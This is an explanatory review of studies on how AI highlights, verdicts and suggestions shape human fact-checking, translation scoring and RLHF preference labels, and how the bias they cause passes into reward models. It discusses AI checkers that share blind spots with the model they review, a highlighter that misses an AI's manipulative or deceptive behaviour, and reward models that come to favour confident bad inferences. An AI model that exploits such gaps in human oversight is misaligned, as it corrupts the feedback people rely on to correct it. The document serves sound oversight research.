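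The task in this experiment named the sentence raters had to check, so the assistant couldn't have drawn their attention away from a flaw elsewhere in the answer. Raters who went wrong must have believed the AI or stopped checking once they had its verdict. The experiment is therefore a good test of persuasion, but it provides little evidence about whether a highlight on one sentence makes people neglect the next one.

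Evidence may have avoided the problem because raters still had to reach the conclusion themselves. The evidence could also be useful when the AI's verdict was wrong, since the AI might have found the right web page but misread it. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified cases as wrong based only on the final verdict, so some of those cases may have contained good quotations.

Setting two opposed arguments side by side prevented over-reliance but didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides. Some raters may have ignored the arguments.

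Raters over-relied on the AI even though the display had warnings in several places that the information could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as a prediction that could be wrong. Over-reliance also persisted in a related experiment where raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

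All nine displays also slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most. A page of evidence gives people more to read, whereas the highlights in the earlier text experiments narrowed what they needed to read and usually saved time.

### What changed as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who had done more fact-checking by then. The raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones.

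Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the uncertain sentences. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

A likely reason is that the raters had moved further ahead of the assistant. Without help, they were at first about 7 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, and later about 14 points. They therefore had less to gain from a correct AI verdict and more correct judgements that a wrong one could overturn. The strongest mammogram readers in the British trial also seemed to lose the most from marks, although that evidence was weaker.

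Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much practice raters got. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Whatever the reason for the improvement, the comparison between aided and unaided raters in the later round shows that this assistant made a more capable group's ratings worse.

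The change in the raters also affects the study's main result. When the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and unaided people rated the other 280 by majority vote, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people had evidence, overall accuracy was 91.3%. But the group with evidence rated later and could include people from the earlier experiments, so some of the gain probably came from experience. In the last round, when both groups worked under the same conditions, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

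A project that tests an assistant once, with new raters, could therefore keep using it after it has become useless or harmful. An assistant can also become more useful if the AI improves faster than the raters. The Gemini model behind this assistant is now old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes overall. It would still have low confidence in some cases, and those are the cases a developer would send to people.

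### Suggested answers and divided questions

The DeepMind experiments covered a single task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets, including science problems, questions about long texts, fact-finding questions and conversations in which people had to spot deception. In most cases people answered the questions themselves instead of rating an AI's answer. The AI, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times.

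The researchers tested assistance on questions where the AI was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the 37.7% the AI achieved alone.

Participants improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI itself answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When these gains are weighted by the AI's accuracy, about two-thirds of the total came from questions it answered correctly. People were mostly adopting its correct suggestions, and the assistance did little to help them catch its mistakes.

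Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did slightly better with help even where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't fit the narrower sense used so far. They were seldom right without help, so they may have had little accuracy to lose. A second suggestion could also help when the first was wrong, but the researchers found that people fixed on the first and tended to discount the second, even when it was correct. The order of a tool's suggestions can therefore affect the result, as the position of a highlight might.

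In another version, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and people answered the ones on which the AI had the lowest confidence. The AI then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by about 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures covers only a few questions, because the 122 questions were spread over eight datasets.

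Dividing the question into smaller ones brought no improvement on any of the three deception datasets. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so nobody considered that possibility. A highlighter could fail in the same way if it marked doubtful facts in an answer whose main fault was manipulating the user.

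Across the larger test set, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority answer from unaided people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy to just 69.3%, because the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions only the people would get right. Xu and colleagues used ordinary online participants, and experts might have corrected the AI more often, especially on the science questions.

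### Error marks on machine translations

The translation studies come closer to testing how highlights affect ratings of AI output. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, professional translators scored translations lower when an AI had marked suspected errors in advance. The number of marks they kept, deleted and added stayed about the same throughout the job. The researchers take this as evidence that the translators did not gradually learn to accept the AI's marks without checking. But the experiment covered only one job, so it can't show what months of practice would do.

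The researchers also asked some translators to repeat their ratings two months later. The correlation between a translator's first and second scores was 0.49 with the marks and 0.22 without them. The marks made translators much more consistent, but neither this nor the closer agreement between raters means their scores were more accurate.

Riley and colleagues tested more directly whether professional translators would delete false marks. In one document for each of two language pairs, they picked random words in which three earlier raters had found nothing wrong and marked them as serious errors. They mixed these marks with real ones from a human rater.

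On average, translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people accepted far more than the rest, including one English–German translator who left 78.8% unchanged. A project could have a serious problem with one or two raters while its average looked acceptable. The false marks were also on random words. A real highlighter's mistakes would usually look more plausible, so people might accept more of them.

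Somewhat reassuringly, people in the same study evidently kept searching for unmarked errors when they started from automatic marks. When they first rated the translations without marks, they found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did. When they later started from the automatic marks, they deleted about a quarter of them and added many of their own. The published averages imply that they ended with about 2.5 times as many errors as the systems had marked in Chinese–English, and 2.8 times as many in English–German.

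Even with a similar total, the translators may have found different errors. They may have accepted automatic marks they would not have made themselves and missed errors elsewhere. They had also rated the same passages before, which could have helped them find errors the second time. This makes it harder to interpret the study's other finding that starting from automatic marks brought people's ratings closer to more thorough human ones.

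### Emphasis in a choice between two answers

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface for preference labeling, in which people choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers instead of scoring a translation from 0 to 100.

DxHF uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's conversation, and the interface prints less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. When people hover over a claim, the interface highlights it and any matching claims in the other answer. They can still read both answers in full.

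Each of 160 people made five choices with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the labels in a public Anthropic dataset, the study's measure of accuracy, 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). Among people who were less than fully certain of their choices, the difference was 6.4 points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each choice.

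This is direct evidence that an interface can change preference labels, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the visual emphasis. In a smaller experiment meant to separate the effects of the features, 36 people each made three choices with each of three versions of the interface.

| Version | Agreement with earlier labels | Choices out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 72 |
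| Without the links between claims | 65.7% | 71 |
| Without the fading of less relevant claims | 63.0% | 68 |

The counts in the last column follow from the number of people and choices. The apparent benefit of fading is only four choices, far too few to distinguish from chance. People also rated the full version most useful, but a feature can feel useful without improving their choices.

Agreement with earlier labels is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the labels record what other crowd workers preferred, and those workers may have missed errors. If DxHF helped someone notice a false statement that the earlier workers had overlooked, the study could count the better choice as a mistake. All the choices came from only ten pairs of answers, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge.

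Relevance differs from accuracy, so shading text by relevance can make a false claim darkest and fade a true one. Splitting an answer into claims may also hide faults in its reasoning. In the penicillin example, "deaths from pneumonia fell" and "penicillin accounts for all of that fall" would probably become separate items. The mistake is in inferring the second from the first, which is easier to see when the sentences are together.

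Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF is poorly suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole answer, and that the model that selects the points to emphasise could introduce its own bias. One participant warned that analysing the claims could mislead people who didn't also read the full text. The interface keeps that text available, but the study doesn't show how often people went back to it.

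### Showing a score beside each option

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change people's choices. Participants compared short paths through a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these rules by playing the game before making any choices.

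The researchers randomly assigned people to see each path with its total score, its regret, or no number. Regret is how many points the path gave up compared with the best possible play. Paths can rank differently on the two measures. For example, a three-move path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination scores −2, while a three-move path straight towards the destination scores −3. The first path has the higher score, but the second may have much lower regret because it leaves the vehicle closer to the 50 points.

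About 40 people in each group compared between 35 and 50 pairs of paths. Nobody told the two groups that saw a number to use it, but their choices followed it more closely than the unaided group's choices did (p < 0.01). The researchers then trained reward functions on the choices. When the training assumed that people choose by the number shown, reward functions trained on those two groups' choices usually led to near-optimal play more often than those trained on unaided choices. For total scores, this advantage disappeared with the largest training sets.

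The experiment shows how a display can influence people's choices and, through them, the learned reward. Participants in every group knew the same rules, so the researchers changed which path people preferred without changing what counted as good play. The two numbers pushed participants towards different ways of judging a path.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Both numbers came from the true rules of the game, whereas a tool that highlights a chatbot's answer can only estimate the answer's true quality. A wrong estimate could push people towards a wrong choice, just as a correct number pushed them towards a useful one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested only correct numbers and describe this part of their work as a proof of concept.

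They also tried methods that don't require knowing the true rules. Training people to judge paths by total score or by regret changed their choices within the same game. When people moved to a different game, only the total-score training still had a significant effect, perhaps because regret was more tiring to calculate. Rewording the question also influenced choices in some cases.

### Which studies tested highlights

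The studies differ in how much they can show about highlights themselves.

| Study | What people judged | What assistance they saw | Did it test highlights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs in code | Quoted lines with written comments | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Accuracy of one sentence | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Mostly answers to questions | Suggested answers or smaller questions | No |
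| Zouhar and colleagues | Errors in a translation and its overall score | Pre-filled error marks | Nearly, but the marks also showed severity |
| Riley and colleagues | Errors in a translation | Pre-filled error marks | Nearly, but the marks also showed severity and type |
| Shi and colleagues (DxHF) | Which of two answers was more helpful | Separate claims, fading and links | Only in the comparison with 36 people |
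| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Which of two paths was better | A score beside each path | No |

The student experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also tested highlights, but these did not mark possible errors. Students judged each answer separately, so they produced no preference labels.

The best evidence on error highlights comes from scores for single translations, which don't directly show how highlights affect preferences. If highlights lowered the scores of two competing translations equally, a rater would still prefer the same one. The preference would change only if the highlights changed one translation's score enough, relative to the other's, to reverse their order.

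## When a highlight improves a preference label and when it biases one

When a highlight changes which answer a reviewer prefers, it can be hard to tell whether the label got better or worse. In mammography, a biopsy can settle whether a mark misled the reader. Some judgements of AI answers can be checked in a similar way, such as whether an answer gives the correct year for Fleming's discovery of penicillin. But reviewers also consider whether an answer is too blunt or too eager to please, and there is no comparable test for those judgements.

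### What the label should record

Whether a highlight biased a label depends on why the developer collected the label. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three possible roles for the people who judge AI answers:

- **Extension.** Reviewers stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every answer, and should choose as the designers would. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 here, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.
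- **Evidence.** Reviewers tell the designers something they don't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people would find a word offensive.
- **Authority.** Reviewers make the decision themselves. A representative group acts as a small legislature, and its choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

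These roles suggest that a highlight improves a label if it moves the label closer to what the developer wanted to record, and biases the label if it moves it further away. This standard works better for a set of labels than for a single one, because people often change their minds for no particular reason, while bias consistently shifts labels in one direction.

| Role of reviewers | What the label should record | A highlight improves it by | A highlight biases it by |
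|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own choice | Pointing out something the designers care about | Giving a point more weight than the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Which answer is more accurate | Revealing an error that reviewers would have missed | Marking a sound passage, or distracting from a worse error |
| Evidence about a community's views | How many people prefer each answer | Correcting a misreading that the community wouldn't make | Stressing something the community wouldn't notice or mind |
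| Authority | The group's own decision | Making the relevant considerations easier to see | Favouring some considerations over others |

The same change in the data can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another. In the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, marks made raters agree more. Agreement is a reasonable sign of quality when everyone is trying to match the facts or the designers, although it is a weaker sign when raters see the same marks. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong check for a community's views or for authority, because the developer then also needs to know about disagreement. If 60 people in 100 prefer an answer and a highlight raises this to 80, the majority still prefers the same answer, but people look less divided in the labels than they were.

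Many projects never tell reviewers which role they have. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harmless the reviewer should apply. Until a developer specifies this, nobody can tell whether a highlight improved the labels.

### A factual answer and a tactful one

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to look over a speech that dates the discovery of penicillin to 1938. The factual answer reads, "The date is wrong. It was 1928." The tactful answer reads, "Your facts are all correct, and the mouldy dish makes a lovely opening." A highlighter that looks for false statements marks "Your facts are all correct". The highlight switches most reviewers' choice from the tactful answer to the factual one.

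If the reviewers' job is extension, the designers can determine whether the highlight improved or biased the labels by judging the pair themselves. Designers of a study aid would probably choose the factual answer, which would mean the highlight improved the labels. Designers of an app for nervous young speakers might choose the tactful answer even after noticing the date, which would mean the highlight biased the labels.

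The highlight clearly made the labels better evidence of which answer is accurate. But it probably made them worse evidence of which answer students would like, because students see no highlights when they use the chatbot and many wouldn't notice the wrong date.

The hardest case is when reviewers have the authority to decide how much bluntness a chatbot should risk for the sake of accuracy. Pointing out that the date is wrong seems proper, since they need to know it, just as a jury needs to be briefed. But this highlighter only looks for false statements, so it will never mark "The date is wrong" as curt. Over thousands of pairs, it would help reviewers notice factual errors but not unkindness, and whoever chose what it looks for would have made part of the reviewers' decision for them.

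Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate questions, each with its own suitable reviewers and checks. Reviewers could then use the highlight when judging accuracy and work without it when judging tone. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each, as Coyne acknowledges, but the highlight would no longer affect that weighting by accident.

### Preferences that form on the spot

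All of this assumes that reviewers have a preference that the highlight can change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that reviewers often don't. They divide responses into four types: genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever stands out, "non-attitudes" from people who have no view but answer anyway, and artefacts of the task, such as a misread question.

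Part of their evidence is 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset, where one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which description came to mind. Another annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a genuine preference.

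Those proportions don't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and classified them by their own judgement. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of the scale. In 16.7% of cases, people's harmfulness ratings for two prompts that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, so their argument applies more to the tactful answer than to the wrong date.

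If they are right, highlights should have larger effects on labels of this kind. A reviewer who already has a view can compare it with the highlight, but one who is still forming a view forms it partly from the highlight. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, describe an online furniture shop whose first page had a background of clouds, which made people think of comfort and made them more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Weber and Johnson also explain that recalling some considerations temporarily makes competing ones harder to recall. A highlight on a date could therefore make a reviewer less likely to think about tone, even after reading every word.

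The effects would also be harder to call errors, since there would be no earlier preference for the label to misrepresent. Removing the highlight doesn't reveal such a preference, because the layout and the question's wording also influence people. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, people sometimes choose A over B yet rate B higher. An unaided label is still a useful comparison for measuring what a highlight changed, but it isn't automatically correct.

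### What the reviewer would prefer on reflection

One could even argue that the label made with the highlight is better. A reviewer who picks the tactful answer without noticing the date might be embarrassed to learn of it and want to change their choice. In that case, the label made with the highlight would better reflect what the reviewer cares about.

Some research on decisions supports this view. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and call for a "building code" to prevent faults in their construction. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer studies in which asking people to think about trade-offs led to more stable statements of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as only stand-ins for people's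 values, which would make a considered preference worth more than a hasty one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a possible test called reflective endorsement, which checks whether a person still supports an outcome when looking back on it.

The case for highlights is strong when they point out a relevant fact the reviewer had missed, but much weaker when they only change how much attention a known fact gets. Moving the highlight would help distinguish these cases. Suppose answers A and B both have a real flaw. If a reviewer prefers B when A's flaw is marked and A when B's flaw is marked, neither label shows a considered preference. Highlights also tend to save time, so it is doubtful that they usually prompt more reflection.

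Asking reviewers whether they stand by a label is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 trials the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and 91% of the time they didn't notice. The page showed only one answer, so some may have forgotten the text. Even so, people who will defend an answer they rejected will probably also defend one that a highlight led them to choose.

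### Comparing two answers

A preference label compares two answers, so a correct highlight on one of them can lead to the wrong choice. If the highlighter marks a wrong date in answer A but misses an invented drug interaction in answer B, a reviewer may reject A even though its error is less serious. A radiologist, by contrast, judges each woman separately, so a correctly marked cancer is a reason to recall her whatever other women's mammograms show.

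Because reviewers compare two answers, a highlighter can also bias labels without changing how many flaws they find. Suppose A and B each have one equally serious flaw, and an unaided reviewer notices each flaw half the time. The reviewer picks the answer with fewer noticed flaws and guesses if the counts are equal, so each answer wins 50% of the time. If the highlighter marks only A's flaw, suppose the chance of noticing it rises to 60% and the chance of noticing B's falls to 40%. Reviewers still notice one flaw per pair on average, and the mammography formula gives a net effect of zero. But they notice only A's flaw 36% of the time and only B's 16% of the time, so B now wins 60% of the comparisons. If the highlighter finds one model's typical flaws more easily than another's, the other model will have this advantage across many pairs.

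### How common flaws are

Flaws in AI answers are far more common than cancers in screening, although the rate varies with the model and the task. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a reviewer reads 100 answers a day and 20 of them have an unmarked flaw. If the highlighter causes the same loss on these as CAD did on whole cancers in the British trial, about 2.3 percentage points, the reviewer will miss an extra flaw about every two days. For a radiologist in ordinary screening, the same loss meant one extra missed cancer about every 17 years.

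The absence of highlights is also less reassuring on an AI answer than on a mammogram. Suppose software marks something in 75% of flawed cases and leaves 80% of sound ones unmarked. At the screening rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about 1 unmarked mammogram in 640 would contain a cancer. If 30% of AI answers had a flaw, about 1 unmarked answer in 8 would contain one. Relying on the absence of marks could therefore be reasonable for mammograms but careless for AI answers.

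### Why voting doesn't remove a shared push

Labelling projects often ask several people to judge the same pair and take the majority choice. This corrects individual lapses well because different people tend to make different mistakes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting helps only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. When every reviewer sees the same highlighter's output, a misleading highlight can leave each of them doing no better than chance and make their errors highly correlated.

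If each of five reviewers is right with probability p, and they err independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When each of five reviewers is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If a misleading highlight lowers individual accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time, less often than a single reviewer. Adding reviewers then makes the result worse. With 101 reviewers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time at 60% individual accuracy, but only about 16% of the time at 45%.

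The starting figure of 60% is realistic, since Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues found a fall of about 15 points when raters saw wrong AI reasoning and verdicts, but highlights alone often have smaller effects. A fall of 4 points, from 60% to 56%, would lower the majority's accuracy from 68% to 61%.

Voting also amplifies the benefit of good highlights, which can hide the harm from misleading ones. Suppose highlights raise individual accuracy to 65% on four-fifths of pairs and lower it to 45% on the remaining fifth, where they mislead reviewers. The majority's average accuracy rises from 68% to 69%, but its accuracy on the misleading pairs is only 41%.

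In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggested labels influenced annotators in the same direction, and majority voting did not remove the effect, even though a theme counted only if three of five annotators chose it. Highlights probably influence annotators less than suggested labels do.

However, people don't always follow AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice. People who had first answered correctly kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI then disagreed. A reviewer who sees the highlight before reading has no first answer to keep. The researchers also calculated how accurate decisions would be if a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second unaided person broke any tie. This method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall,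 though it was less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for evidence that skilled forecasters were pushed in the same direction after ChatGPT's release. Their forecasts moved towards those of AI models, but no more than expected from both moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters could also choose whether to consult a chatbot, whereas a labelling tool shows everyone the same highlight.

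### When the highlighter shares the model's blind spots

A highlighter built on the model under review, or on a closely related model, may miss the reviewed model's errors, leaving them unmarked for every reviewer. Tests of AI models as checkers suggest that this risk is real, although they did not involve showing highlights to people.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check their own and one another's answers to problems in maths, logic and factual knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Improvements were largest when models checked answers from a different family.

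*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

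Using another developer's model therefore helps less than you might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge the same 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Across a wider set of leading models, judges from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another.

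In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When the model that had written a set of code and documents reviewed them twice, it found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

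In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors were least correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones, at 0.07. But the small models were right on about two-thirds of the pairs, so a highlighter built on one would share fewer blind spots with a leading model and have many more of its own.

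## How the bias passes into the reward model

A reward model can learn the effect of highlights on reviewers even though its input doesn't include them, because the highlighter selects passages based on the same text that the reward model receives.

### A penalty on whatever attracts marks

Suppose each mark makes an answer a little less appealing. Let r(y) be the score that answer y would earn from reviewers who see no highlights, h(y) the number of marks on it, and g the amount each mark takes off. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes:

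P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − g[h(A) − h(B)])

If A and B are equally good, A has two marks, B has none and g is 0.3, reviewers choose A only 35% of the time. Grouping the terms for each answer gives:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([r(A) − g h(A)] − [r(B) − g h(B)])

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with r(y) − g h(y) as the score. Since h(y) depends only on the text, so does the new score, and with enough labels the reward model will learn it. The fit will look excellent because the biased scores match the labels better than r(y) would.

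The penalty for highlighted text is useful if the highlighter marks only real flaws. If it instead marks every date and figure so that reviewers will check them, correct dates lose points too, and the reward model comes to favour answers with few specifics. Replacing "1928" with "the early twentieth century" could then raise the score of an answer about penicillin.

There is some evidence that g is positive for marks that suggest errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, raters gave lower scores when they saw an AI's marks. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that labellers gave AI answers an average rating of 5.6 without help and 4.9 with AI-written critiques, though critiques, unlike highlights, also make an argument. For highlights that make an answer look well supported, like the coloured facts that Nguyen and colleagues showed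 to students, g would be negative, and the reward model would favour whatever features of an answer attract those highlights.

Labels alone can't separate the penalty from real quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a very similar formula, in which each annotator has a bias towards answers with some attribute, such as length. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting it from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels therefore show how the annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they all share. If every reviewer sees the same highlights, the labels look the same whether reviewers dislike the marked passages or are reacting to the marks. Separating the two requires outside information, such as labels from reviewers who saw no highlights.

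The reward model must also be able to predict the marks. If a tool boxes random words for each reviewer, nothing in the text reveals where the boxes were, so they only add noise. Marks that depend on outside knowledge are partly predictable. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which scores answers on a fixed list of features, points out that a reward model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information missing from its inputs. If a reward model hasn't learned that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, it can't predict that the tool will mark "1938" but not "1928". It might learn only that dates attract marks, and lower the score slightly for every date, right or wrong.

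### Why random mistakes usually do less harm

Reviewers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the text, such as clicking the wrong button. If a fraction e of labels flip at random, the chance that the label favours A changes from P to:

e + (1 − 2e)P

As long as e, the share of labels flipped, is below one half, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, but by less. With 20% of labels flipped, a score gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.99 and a gap of 1 to about 0.57. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit these smaller gaps perfectly, because two gaps of 0.57 add up to more than 0.99, but each pair keeps its order.

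A penalty on marks can reverse the order of A and B. If A should score 0.5 higher than B but has two more marks, and the penalty per mark, g, is again 0.3, A scores 0.1 lower. Collecting more labels averages out random flips, but it also makes the reward model more likely to learn this wrong order.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, training on its scores will improve the language model, even if the scores themselves are inexact. They also prove that certain training losses preserve this ranking even when some preference labels are randomly flipped. Their proofs assume unlimited labels and the same flip rate for every pair of answers.

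When labels are limited, random mistakes can still make a reward model much less accurate. In one test, a reward model learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to pick the larger digit. With the standard logistic loss, flipping 40% of the labels cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, and noise had changed 33.6% of them. The results still followed the predicted scaling trend, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

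Real labeling mistakes are rarely this random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50%, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested how much the location of mistakes matters by flipping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. Flipping 10% at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Highlights probably have the most influence on these close choices, where reviewers have no strong view.

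But a systematic error isn't always worse than a random one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the labels in a dataset of graded preferences. A systematic shift left the reward model's accuracy on two benchmarks almost unchanged, while random errors lowered it gradually. How much harm a systematic error does probably depends on whether it favours a textual feature that a language model can then produce more often. A general benchmark may also contain few of the flaws that a particular highlighter misses.

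Even a small shift can matter if it recurs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether stress could push raters' choices in one direction. They have no measurements to test this hypothesis, but their arithmetic applies to any consistent push. Moving the chance of a choice from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the fitted score gap by 0.12. Hiring more raters gives a more precise measurement of this shift but does not reduce it.

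### When highlights hide a flaw

The formula with g assumes that marks change how much reviewers like an answer. Marks can also change which flaws reviewers notice, and this affects the reward model differently.

Suppose one answer has a flaw and the other has none. A reviewer who notices the flaw picks the clean answer, and one who doesn't notice it guesses. If a share q of reviewers notice, the clean answer wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. The penalty that the reward model learns for the flaw is the logarithm of the odds:

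penalty = ln[(1 + q)/(1 − q)]

Suppose that without highlights, 60% of reviewers notice any given flaw. The clean answer wins 80% of the time, and the penalty is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Then suppose a highlighter that finds wrong dates but not bad inferences raises the share of reviewers who notice wrong dates to 80% and lowers the share who notice bad inferences to 40%. The last row of the table shows what happens if the flaw also makes an answer more attractive in some other way, worth 1.0 in reward.

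| | Any flaw, no highlights | Wrong date, with highlights | Bad inference, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who notice | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Labels that favour the clean answer | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Learned penalty | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Net reward for a flaw that earns 1.0 | −0.39 | −1.20 | +0.15 |

Suppose 80% of flaws are wrong dates and 20% are bad inferences. If label accuracy with highlights is 90% for wrong dates and 70% for bad inferences, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%). A team that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the highlights had worked.

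The reward model can now train a language model to make bad inferences. The claim that penicillin accounts for the whole fall in deaths is simple and confident, and reviewers may like that. If this appeal adds 1.0 to the reward, the claim used to lower the reward by 0.39 overall and now raises it by 0.15. The highlights cause this reversal for any bad inference whose appeal is worth between 0.85 and 1.39. A bad inference with less appeal still lowers the reward, while one with more raised it even without highlights.

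### What the example depends on

The numbers are invented, and the result depends most on how much the share of reviewers who notice a flaw falls. Bad inferences worth 1.0 outweigh their penalty only if fewer than about 46% of reviewers notice them, a fall of at least 14 percentage points from the original 60%. Some experiments on images found falls that large when people trusted the marks, but in the British mammography trial the fall was about 4 points for single features. A fall of 3.7 points would lower the penalty only from 1.39 to 1.27, and far fewer flaws would then outweigh it.

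The share of flaws that the highlighter can find affects label accuracy but not the penalty for the flaws it misses. If 95% of flaws were wrong dates, the labels would be 89% accurate, but the penalty for a bad inference would still be 0.85. A better highlighter can therefore make the labels look more reliable on average without solving the problem. However, the reward model might learn the penalty for bad inferences less accurately, because the data would contain so few of them.

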